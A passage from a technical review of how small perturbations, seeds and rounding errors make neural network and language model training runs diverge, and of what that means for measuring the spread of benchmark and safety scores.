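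*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proves that a form of chaos occurs in gradient descent on a problem with many weights. The task is to find two vectors u and v whose inner product equals a target number. The paper derives the exact learning rate above which gradient descent from a given starting point fails to converge. Close to that limit, any neighbourhood of the starting point, however small, contains points that lead to solutions of every possible size and others that lead to a saddle. If a penalty on large weights is added, the boundary between convergence and failure becomes a fractal.

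All those solutions have the same inner product, so they compute the same function, however far apart their weights are. Liang and Montúfar also observed chaotic behaviour in deep networks trained on real data, but their exact results concern learning rates near the limit of convergence. They describe the dynamics as stable at smaller learning rates.

### From small networks to large ones

A single step of plain gradient descent can widen the gap between two runs where the curvature is negative or above 2/η. This follows from algebra, so it holds for networks of any size. The same argument applies to Adam after rescaling each weight's gradient, though Adam's running averages add further coordinates. Ridges exist at every learning rate, so gaps probably grow somewhat early in training in large models too. How much they grow over thousands of steps has to be measured in those models, because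 results from small networks can't settle it.

The largest network for which Jiménez-González and colleagues report exponents had 789,258 weights and biases, less than a thousandth as many as a billion-weight language model, and they set its target accuracy at only 30% on a ten-class image task. They also used constant, deliberately high learning rates, whereas developers of language models normally use mini-batches, Adam and a learning rate that changes during training. Herrmann and colleagues did train with SGD, and they found early stretching followed by slow, non-exponential separation. Their result is therefore a better guide to ordinary training than the exponents of 0.33 and 0.68, although their networks were also tiny.

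Measuring the mechanism directly takes a lot of computation. The Hessian of a billion-weight model has 10¹⁸ entries, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) calls computing its spectrum infeasible. It checks an approximate measure of sharpness against the true value only on a model with 14 million weights. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) uses a substitute that takes less computation to show that familiar patterns in sharpness also occur in language models with up to 7 billion weights. However, sharpness covers only the overshooting case, not the negative curvature that dominated in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments.

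It is easier to measure how fast neighbouring runs separate than to explain why they do. Researchers can multiply a vector by the Hessian without storing the whole matrix, so they can follow a single displacement through training using a modest multiple of the usual compute. They can also compare slightly perturbed copies of a network, as Kwok and colleagues did with larger networks.

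## Do larger networks and language models diverge in the same way?

In larger networks too, a tiny early difference between runs can lead to very different final weights. But researchers have not found that the difference keeps growing exponentially throughout training. It grows quickly at first and then levels off, and in language models its average growth rate depends heavily on which part of training is measured.

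### Nudging one copy of a network

In the most controlled version of the experiment, described earlier, Kwok and colleagues made a small change to one of two copies of a network and trained both with the same noise. They also made the arithmetic deterministic, so that without the change the two copies ended up identical.

Frankle et al. and Fort et al. had run similar experiments in 2020, but they gave the copies different batches after the split. They found that copies split after the first few epochs ended up in the same basin (here, a connected low-loss region of weights). A single nudge can be much smaller than the noise from different batches, and the experimenter can choose exactly when to apply it.

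To tell whether two copies ended in the same basin, Kwok and colleagues used the loss barrier. They moved in a straight line from one set of weights, θ, to the other, θ′, and looked for the largest rise in loss above what the two ends would suggest:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Here α ranges from 0 to 1. In the earlier one-weight example, L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)², runs that end at −1 and +1 both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is ¼, so the barrier is ¼. If both runs end at +1, the barrier is zero.

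Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier with about a million weights, which they trained for 25,000 steps on small photographs in ten classes. Changing the initial weights by only 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier. So did a similarly tiny change to a single weight, which altered the network less than the rounding errors of ordinary GPU training do. Summers and Dinneen (2021), whom Chang and colleagues cite, had found that changing one bit of one initial weight made final performance vary between runs about as much as any other source of randomness did.

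This extreme sensitivity faded quickly. The same nudges led to much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large nudges, 10% of the initial weights' size, produced any barrier.

Copies nudged at step 0 and copies nudged at step 125 go through the same training from step 125 onwards, so the extra harm from the earlier nudge must arise in the first 125 steps. Presumably the gap grows much larger during those steps or turns towards more sensitive directions. The learning rate was still rising then, because the warm-up (its gradual increase at the start of training) lasted 500 steps.

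The barriers don't seem to come from reordered neurons. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to reorder the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as it could, and the barriers stayed as high as before. A better matching might still lower them, but the same kind of algorithm reduces barriers between networks that start from different weights.

A longer warm-up made training more stable, as did a wider network with fewer layers, but even the two together did not remove the sensitivity at the start. Switching to the Adam optimiser made training less stable. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), so its evidence on both is unclear.

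### No exponential growth over the whole run

If the gap between the copies stayed small enough for a linear approximation to hold, it could grow exponentially, and its final size would be proportional to the size of the nudge. Kwok and colleagues tested this by tracking the distance and loss barrier between the copies through training. Neither grew exponentially, and the curves were nearly the same for every size of nudge, although the largest nudge was 1,000 times the smallest.

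That rules out a single exponential rate for the whole run, but a short exponential phase at the start could still have occurred. In the same-seed reruns of a language model, gaps grew by roughly 9% per step on average over the first 100 steps. At that rate, a gap that starts 1,000 times smaller than another needs only about 80 extra steps to reach the same size. In a run of 25,000 steps, that delay is 0.3% of training and would be almost invisible on a plot of the whole run.

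Their fine-tuning experiments show that the size of the nudge can matter very little. They took a larger image classifier, already trained on a 100-class task, and trained two copies for 20,000 more steps on a 10-class task. When they nudged one copy at the start by 0.001% of the initial weights' size, the copies ended 39.4 apart. A nudge of 0.1% led to a distance of 39.5, and one of 1% to 40.4. Making the nudge 1,000 times larger therefore increased the final distance by only 2.5%. Delaying the nudge until a tenth of the way through fine-tuning reduced the distance slightly, to about 38.

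The final distance depended on the training task and hardly at all on the size of the nudge. With the two tasks swapped, the same small nudges at the beginning led to distances of about 68. The weak dependence on the nudge is a problem for the proposal's second step, because the formula d(0)·e^(λt) makes the final distance proportional to the nudge.

In the runs fine-tuned on the 10-class task, all barriers were zero to two decimal places. The copies had moved far apart but stayed in the same basin. In image classifiers trained from scratch, larger final distances usually came with higher barriers. Distance can therefore indicate a change of basin in those classifiers, but not in these fine-tuning runs.

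### Language models are less predictable

In the image classifiers, more pretraining generally made fine-tuning more stable, but language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text answers or follows from another. Earlier nudges during fine-tuning still led to higher barriers.

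They speculate that this checkpoint had overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle, citing its lower accuracy on the two tasks before fine-tuning. That evidence is weak because all three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. After fine-tuning, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks.

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems for 5,000 steps, starting from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Later checkpoints could again have higher barriers. There were only two runs per setting, so these results show that the pattern from image classifiers can fail, but not how often.

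The link between distance and barriers was weak or absent in BERT but clearer in OLMo. Even an accurate prediction of the final distance between two BERT runs would therefore be weak evidence of whether they were in the same basin.

Sensitivity can also return after the start of training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) studied language models during pretraining, counting the optimiser's running averages as part of the training state. At one sensitive checkpoint, changing the weights by 10⁻⁵ and training for 200 more steps changed the most probable next token in 35.7% of cases and changed 16.2% of benchmark answers, while the loss on held-out text stayed close to that of the unperturbed run.

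Such sensitivity was concentrated in particular stretches of training, which the researchers could identify with a score computed from the model's state. The same stretches stood out whether they trained for 200 more steps or 2,000. The researchers could also control the sensitivity with little overhead. For the proposal, this concentration means that a rate measured in the first few hundred steps could miss a later sensitive period. An average over the whole run would include that period but dilute it with long stretches of low sensitivity.

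### Rounding errors in a billion-parameter model

The most detailed measurements of distance in a language model come from the same-seed reruns of Chang and colleagues. They report relative distance, meaning the Euclidean distance between two sets of weights divided by the overall size of one set. If the two sets have the same size, simple geometry gives

relative distance = √(2(1 − c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical weights have c = 1 and a distance of 0. In a space with a billion dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so c is about 0 and the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Two of the released models with different seeds ended with a cosine of 0.0004 and a distance of 1.42.

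The table covers runs with the same seed. The first two rows come from short test runs and the others from a full rerun that Chang and colleagues compared with the original model. The distances for steps 2,500 and 35,000 were calculated by assuming that runs with different seeds were also about 1.41 apart at those steps.

| Step | Relative distance | Share of the distance between different seeds | Average growth rate since step 1 |
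|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000025 | 0.0002% | – |
| 100 | 0.019 | 1.3% | 0.09 per step |
| 2,500 | about 1.2 | 86% | 0.005 per step |
| 35,000 | about 1.3 | 94% | 0.0004 per step |
| 69,369 | 1.34 | 94% | 0.0002 per step |

Over the first 100 steps, the distance grows at an average rate of 0.09, doubling about every 8 steps. By the end of training, the average rate since step 1 is more than 400 times smaller. Most of that fall is due to saturation, since the distance has little room left to grow after step 2,500. An evaluator could therefore report very different rates from these runs by choosing when to stop measuring.

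Even the early rate does not establish exponential growth, since growth in proportion to t^1.94 fits the measurements at steps 1 and 100 equally well. The measurement at step 2,500 can't distinguish the two either, because the distance would have saturated by then in both cases. It would have reached 1.41 by about step 150 under continued exponential growth and by about step 920 under the power law. Chang and colleagues plot the distance at each of the first 100 steps but don't fit a growth law to it.

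Rounding also adds new differences at every step. If each step contributed an independent error as large as the first, the growth rate needed to reach 0.019 by step 100 would be 0.08 rather than 0.09.

Differences in hardware do not explain the result. In the short tests, two runs on the same machine were 0.019 apart after 100 steps, and runs on different machines with the same type of GPU were 0.020 apart. Chang and colleagues also completed a second full rerun on the same hardware and software as the first, and the two ended 93.5% as far apart as runs with different seeds.

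A smaller model, with 150 million parameters, behaved similarly. After 1,250 steps, two runs with the same seed were 1.12 apart, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds.

The same-seed runs remained slightly similar. The first full rerun ended with a cosine of 0.11 to the original, possibly because both still carried traces of their shared initial weights. This similarity had only a slight effect on which jailbreaks worked. The separation between the weights was not visible in the loss on held-out text. After step 10,000, the reruns' losses stayed within 0.011 of the average for the three released models, whose own losses differed from that average by up to 0.008.

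Runs with different seeds start at a relative distance of about 1.41, because their random initial weights are almost at right angles. They were still 1.41 apart at step 1,250 in the 150-million-parameter model, and they ended 1.42 apart in the billion-parameter model. Safety evaluators would compare runs like these, but the relative distance between them never goes through a phase of exponential growth from which to measure a rate.

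The fixed level also weakens the proposal's second step more generally. Any two large models with unrelated weights of similar size will be about 1.41 apart, whether their training was stable or chaotic and whether or not their answers agree. Because this distance is nearly the same for all such pairs, it can't predict which recipes give more variable safety scores.

### Post-training keeps repeated runs closer

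Repeated post-training runs stay much closer together. Chang and colleagues post-trained one base model twice with the same seed, and the two resulting models were 6.4 apart in Euclidean distance. Models post-trained from the same base model with different seeds were 34.3 apart on average, more than five times as far.

Squaring these distances makes them easier to compare with the variances discussed earlier. The squared distance between same-seed runs was 3.5% of the squared distance between different-seed runs in post-training and 89% in full pretraining.

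The figure of 6.4 comes from a single pair, but other runs support the contrast. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds after changing how the software divided the work among GPUs, which changed the order of some additions. Each new model was 7.4 to 10.3 away from its original, still far less than the distance between models trained with different seeds.

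The post-training data and batch sizes imply about 16,000 steps. Same-seed pretraining runs covered 86% of the distance between seeds in 2,500 steps, so a lack of steps doesn't explain the difference between pretraining and post-training. One likely reason is the low learning rate, at most 0.00003. Another is that post-training starts from a trained model, and Kwok and colleagues generally found trained models to be more stable starting points than random weights. Nobody has separated these two effects in the post-training runs.

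The contrast between same-seed and different-seed runs also depends on the training stage. Chang and colleagues checked this on a related model, OLMo 2 1B, by repeating only preference tuning, the last stage of their post-training. A same-seed repeat ended 1.67 away from the original run, and runs with different seeds ended about 3.05 away. The distance between seeds was smaller at this stage, and rounding accounted for a larger share of it.

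All these post-training distances are small next to the differences between base models. In the same check, a model that Chang and colleagues had post-trained was 4,955 away from the developer's published version, while their own two post-training seeds were only 43 apart. The larger distance arose because the developer had started from a different checkpoint in the same repository.

In post-training, most of the distance between runs with different seeds comes from seeing the examples in a different order. Runs with the same seed see them in the same order, so a growth rate measured between them would reflect only the small part of the separation that comes from rounding.

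### Predictions converge and diverge

Weights that are unrelated can still produce similar predictions, and the similarity between predictions changes during training in a way that relative distance does not show. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions p and q over the next token s differ:

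KL(p, q) = Σₛ p(s) · ln( p(s) / q(s) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in ordinary text. They found four phases:

| Steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
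|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing yet; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | How to make better use of long contexts |

Agreement between models rises between steps 16 and 256 because every model is learning the same table of token frequencies. It then falls even though the loss keeps improving, which is possible because two models can both become more accurate while their predictions grow less alike. Suppose the correct probability of a token is 50%, and both models start by giving it 10%. If one moves to 35% and the other to 65%, both are more accurate, but they now differ by 30 percentage points.

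In the last phase, runs of larger models became similar again faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models hardly did so, and ended about as different from one another as they had been before training. Runs ended up similar on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but further apart on rare tokens than they had started.

A rate based on predictions would therefore be negative between steps 16 and 256, positive between 256 and 2,000, and negative again later in the larger models. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still warming up during the fastest changes, which may have shaped the phases. But they found a similar overall pattern when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, and BERT models with different seeds also showed the last two phases.

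The models came from the *PolyPythias* suite, which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) built to study differences between seeds. It contains ten pretraining runs at each of the five sizes, each lasting 143,000 steps. In their own analysis, van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds chose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

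Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. Late in training, next-token predictions became more similar again in the larger models, but agreement on answers did not recover, so the choice of measure affects whether runs seem to be converging.

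### Outlier runs and the spread in loss

Most of the fifty PolyPythias runs performed similarly overall to others of their size. Van der Wal and colleagues found two exceptions, both among the ten runs of the largest model. These two runs ended with benchmark accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average, and were the only ones with sudden spikes in loss.

Van der Wal and colleagues used the outliers to test whether the course of training might reveal how a run will end, an idea close to the proposal. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread. They then divided training into five states with a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one of the states too early and never made the usual transition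 to the next, and this happened well before their benchmark scores fell.

Among the ten largest models, the time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variance in final accuracy. However, the regression was fitted and evaluated on the same ten runs, and two of them were outliers, both of which can inflate the figure. At the next size down, which had no outliers, the same method accounted for only 3%.

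Weight statistics also failed as an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least the first 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict the result reliably, so stopping there would save a developer only 16% of the training cost. The test does not rule out that a rate of separation would work better, but it shows that a clear early difference between runs may not be enough for a useful forecast.

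Among healthy runs, the spread in loss is small. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens, with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of 0.0105 for both together. The measured value is lower, which is what we would expect if either source alone were enough to trigger most of the variation. But a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the combined effect may not actually be smaller than the sum. Even so, fixing only the initial weights, or only the data order, would probably leave most of the spread in place.

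A standard deviation of 0.008 between runs is only about 0.2% of a single model's loss, which was about 3.6 according to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted. But averaging the predictions of three models trained with different seeds reduced the loss to below 3.43. That improvement is about twenty times the standard deviation, and averaging can produce it only if the models make different errors. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit.

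## Do runs that end far apart behave differently?

Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same answer to every input. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = 2·tanh(x) + 1·tanh(3x)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. Its weights are the numbers inside the functions, 1 and 3, and the numbers in front of them, 2 and 1. Swapping the two neurons turns the list (1, 3, 2, 1) into (3, 1, 1, 2), a relative distance of 0.82, but it only changes the order of a sum. This freedom is called permutation symmetry, and a layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of both of a neuron's weights changes nothing either. Doing this to both neurons gives (−1, −3, −2, −1), which is as far from the original as weights of that size can be.

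Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that two runs could end as copies of each other with the neurons reordered, but consider this extremely unlikely. That seems right for exact copies, and reordering neurons did not lower the loss barriers in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. But the distance between two models' weights still mixes real differences with differences in neuron order, which don't affect the models' answers. Comparing the answers is safer, for instance by measuring the share of test examples on which the two models disagree.

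### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two models that are each right on 90% of examples might agree on everything or disagree on as many as 20%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this disagreement for a 14-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. They then removed all the usual randomness and changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their example.

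| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding on the GPU | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Last bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit had nearly the same effect as changing everything. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, more than 10 points after the third, and only about 0.1 points at the end. Although the final accuracies were close, a typical pair of finished models still disagreed on one picture in ten.

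The result also held for a small language model, where a one-bit change led to disagreement on 17.7% of predictions, compared with 17.4% for all sources together. It was weaker for handwritten digits (0.30% against 0.56%) and absent in linear models, where a one-bit change altered no test predictions. Adding a single hidden layer brought the sensitivity back.

Jordan (2023) confirmed the finding in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (first titled *Calibrated Chaos*), but showed that it depends on how long the networks train. He multiplied one initial weight by 1.001. After short training, the altered and original networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of pictures, while networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 passes through the data, disagreement was 5.14% for the altered weight and 5.19% for different seeds. Differences in behaviour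 therefore level off much as distance does, at a level that hardly depends on the size of the first disturbance.

### How much of the spread comes from the test

Some of the variation in scores between runs arises because a test has a limited number of questions. Suppose every run answers 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40, independently of the rest. The average score is 80%, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25) = 3.2 points. One run may score 84% and another 76%, although both would score 80% on an unlimited number of similar questions.

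Now suppose that half the runs have a 60% chance on each borderline question and the other half only 40%. Their long-run scores are 84% and 76%, so the runs really do differ, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A longer test removes the first kind of variation but not the second:

| Standard deviation of scores | 100 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs equally good | 3.2 | 0.3 |
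| Runs really differ | 5.1 | 4.0 |

To separate the two, Jordan checks whether errors on different questions tend to occur in the same runs. Let n be the number of questions and εᵢ the share of runs that get question i wrong. His estimate is

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [ variance of scores − (1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

The subtracted term is the variance that would arise if each run's errors were independent coin tosses. For the second case in the table, with 100 questions, the variance of scores is 25.6 squared points and the coin-toss term is 10. The estimate is 15.8, close to the true value of 16. Jordan proved that the estimate is correct on average over randomly drawn test sets.

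He applied it to 60,000 fully trained runs of a nine-layer classifier on the same kind of photographs. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart on the 10,000-image test set, and the standard deviation was 0.149 points. Independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The estimated true standard deviation was only 0.033 points, so nearly all the variance came from the finite size of the test set. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. With much shorter training, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, out of an observed 0.56.

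Finished models with nearly equal average accuracy can still differ on individual pictures. About 36% of runs classified one test picture correctly, and about 61% classified another correctly. These differences between runs cancel out in the average, and Jordan's analysis treats them as noise. Similar differences on individual prompts can still matter for safety, because an attacker may need only one prompt that works.

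Jordan also explains why the test-set noise has the size it does. In a task with two classes, suppose a share q of runs labels an example positive. Collections of trained networks are often calibrated, meaning that about a share q of such examples really are positive. The average error rate on them is then 2q(1 − q), and the coin-toss variance is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. For n examples, this gives

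variance of scores ≈ error rate / (2n)

For a 10% error rate and 1,000 test examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Its predictions closely matched the measured spread across 511 two-class tasks (R² = 0.996). An evaluator can apply it after a single run, without measuring how fast runs separate, so it offers the kind of saving that the proposal seeks. But it predicts only the noise from a limited test set, not the real differences between runs.

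### Inputs unlike the training data

Accuracy varies more between runs when the test differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated the true standard deviation of their accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034 points on the standard test and 0.071 on a newer one collected to match it. On three sets of deliberately different pictures, it ranged from 0.179 to 0.257, with the highest value for sketches. The variance on sketches was more than 50 times that on the standard test.

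Unstable fine-tuning is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) had already given a reason to expect large differences between runs on unfamiliar inputs. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. That data doesn't favour any one of these models, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine how the finished model behaves on other inputs. Testing one model could reveal a flaw in the data that affects every run in the same way, but measuring how much the models vary requires testing several.

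In one study, 50 image classifiers differed only in their seeds. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Independent errors on the 50,000 test images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the models differed in how well they handled pixelation. Other distortions increased the spread less. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

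A run's result on the ordinary test did little to predict its results on the distorted ones. Jordan likewise found that scores on one unusual test set barely predicted scores on another. The exception was two sets that both contained many sketches, and even there one score explained only 14% of the variance in the other. A developer therefore can't identify the more robust runs from their ordinary benchmark scores.

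D'Amour and colleagues saw similar effects in practical applications. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such images did not easily explain the difference. Language models that differed only in their pretraining or fine-tuning seed varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. In *The Unreliable Narrator*, Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026) found that changing the software environment could change a recurrent network's internal states while its predictions stayed robust. They argue that this casts doubt on the network's reliability when it extrapolates.

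Safety tests are often short, which adds noise. Jailbreak prompts look unlike ordinary requests, and unfamiliar inputs tend to expose real differences between runs. The small true variance Jordan found on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence about safety scores. Testers may also select prompts because an earlier model failed on them. If that leaves more borderline prompts in the test, the coin-toss variance rises too.

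Many jailbreak prompts share a template, so their outcomes can depend on one another. Suppose the 40 borderline questions in the example come from four templates, ten from each, and a run either resists all ten prompts from a template or fails on all ten. The standard deviation of the score is then 10 points instead of 3.2, and adding more prompts from the same four templates would not reduce it. Under Jordan's formula, most of this spread would correctly count as a real difference between runs, but the runs might differ only on those four templates and not on jailbreaks in general.

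The formula itself carries over because its proof does not assume independent errors. It is equivalent to averaging the covariance between different questions, so randomness in sampling a model's answers also drops out if each prompt is sampled separately. Evaluators should use the formula to test whether errors are independent rather than assume it.

### Larger spread in small groups

Runs can also differ more on some groups of people than they do on average. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten classifiers on photographs of celebrities. The standard deviation of accuracy for older people was up to 3.3 times that for the whole dataset. For men, the standard deviation of the false negative rate (the share of positive cases that a model misses) was up to 4.6 times the overall figure. Positive examples of older people made up only 2.5% of the training data, and positive examples of men only 0.8%.

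Part of this effect comes from group size, because a rate measured on fewer examples is noisier. Men made up 1,387 of the 24,267 positive examples. If the test set had similar proportions and errors were independent, the standard deviation for men would be √(24,267/1,387) = 4.2 times the overall one, which is close to the reported 4.6. For the accuracy on older people, group size alone would give a ratio of about 2.1, which does not fully explain the observed 3.3. But with only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

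D'Amour and colleagues checked for this problem in ten models that classify skin conditions. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images to create random groups of the same sizes, then measured how much accuracy on each group varied between models. In the original groups, accuracy had varied noticeably more for two of the skin types. Random groups often varied as much as one of these (p = 0.29) but seldom as much as the other (p = 0.03), which suggests a real difference between runs for that skin type, though the researchers call the result exploratory.

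In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict income and measured the gap in error rates between men and women. The gap varied widely across 50 runs with different data orders, but little across 50 runs with different initial weights and the same data order. In the runs with the same data order, the gaps also rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. They traced the variation in the gap to predictions that change more easily for under-represented groups.

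This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen, who found that initial weights mattered as much as data order. The results may differ because Ganesh and colleagues' networks behaved like the map x → 0.9x + ξ, in which runs with the same noise converge and only recent noise matters. Ganesh and colleagues did find that the latest updates largely determined the gap, regardless of earlier training. They therefore propose measuring the variation between epochs of one run in place of the variation between runs.

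That would save far more computation than measuring a rate of separation, but it fails if each run settles into its own behaviour, as runs of a Pólya urn do. Language model training runs may also settle this way, because a falling learning rate would make late checkpoints of one run resemble each other.

### Riddled basins

Small disturbances can make a system's path unpredictable without making its outcome unpredictable. In the logistic map, for example, typical trajectories separate quickly but all cover the same interval in the same proportions. For the loss with valleys at −1 and +1, at a low learning rate, the paths are simple, and it is uncertain which valley a run will end in only if the run starts close to the ridge between them. Halving the uncertainty in the starting value halves the share of starting points whose outcome is uncertain.

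Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* that the outcome of neural network training can be unpredictable no matter how precisely we know the starting weights. A basin is the set of starting weights that lead to the same outcome. It is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, also contains a region of starting weights that lead to a different outcome.

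Their smallest example is a network with two tanh neurons and four weights, fitted to eight random data points by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 2.5. If the two neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. These networks form a plane in the four-dimensional weight space, and a run that starts exactly on this plane never leaves it. The same is true of a second plane, formed by networks whose two neurons have exactly opposite weights.

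Ly and Gong calculated four Lyapunov exponents for runs on the first plane:

| Direction | Exponents per step |
|---|---|
| Along the plane | +0.156 and +0.026 |
| Away from the plane | −0.065 and −0.205 |

The positive exponents mean that a run moves chaotically within the plane, and the negative ones mean that the plane attracts typical runs that start close to it. But the exponents are long-run averages, and a small distance from the plane grows during some stretches of training. The finite-time value of the −0.065 exponent was positive in 25% of 32-step windows, 9% of 128-step windows and 0.8% of 512-step windows.

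A run that spends long enough in the stretching regions moves away from the first plane and either ends on the other plane or has weights that grow without limit. Every starting point that leads to the first plane has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to one of these outcomes instead.

To measure the effect, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks for each of several perturbation sizes ε. The two networks in a pair differed by at most ε in each weight. The share of pairs with different outcomes, f(ε), followed a power law:

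f(ε) ∝ εᵠ, with φ = 0.0126

φ is the uncertainty exponent, which is 1 for the loss with two valleys. Here it is 0.0126, so halving the chance of a changed outcome requires dividing ε by 2^(1/0.0126), or almost 10²⁴. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, which adds about nine digits of precision, would reduce the chance by only about 22%.

But most of this unpredictability makes no difference to behaviour. Reversing the signs of one neuron's weights turns any network on the first plane into one on the second with exactly the same outputs, even though Ly and Gong count the two planes as different outcomes. Only the runs that grow without limit, or end away from both planes, fail in a way a user could notice. Riddling also depends on the learning rate. Ly and Gong found none in this network at 0.1 and a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1.

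### How far the deep-network evidence goes

Ly and Gong's larger test used a 12-layer network with 12,036 weights to classify handwritten digits. They deliberately mislabelled half the training images and gave every run the same batches. They defined a run's outcome as the set of neurons whose weights shrank to almost zero during training. A grid of starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes.

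The chance that two nearby starts led to different outcomes stayed almost constant while ε varied over ten orders of magnitude, giving φ = 0.000 ± 0.002. The result was the same on CPUs, where training was fully deterministic. With the last bit of a single weight flipped, 60.7% of networks reached one particular outcome and the rest reached others. This is good evidence that greater precision would not make the outcome predictable in practice, and it is consistent with Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment.

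It is weaker evidence for riddling in the strict sense. Ly and Gong could not directly analyse the stability of the large network's attractors, so they inferred from other studies that the network meets the mathematical conditions for riddling. Ordinary sensitivity could also explain the constant share. The 30 passes through the data amount to about 14,000 steps, over which an average growth rate of only 0.0016 per step would multiply a gap by 10¹⁰. Every gap they tested could therefore have saturated before the outcome was settled.

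Strict riddling is also a property of infinitely long training. After a fixed number of steps, a smooth network's final weights depend continuously on its initial ones, so a small enough change to the initial weights has almost no effect. Ly and Gong's claim that no algorithm can predict the destination for practically all starting points also concerns the infinite limit. The result of a finite run can be found by doing the training.

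The 1,772 outcomes can't be counted as 1,772 kinds of behaviour, because two networks that lost different neurons from the same layer may be the same network with its neurons relabelled. Excluding runs in which all the weights shrank towards zero, average test accuracy was 97.6 ± 0.5%. If 0.5 is a standard deviation, it exceeds the 0.15 points that independent errors on 10,000 test images could produce, so some networks were probably more accurate than others. But Ly and Gong did not compare the networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs, where D'Amour and colleagues found the largest differences.

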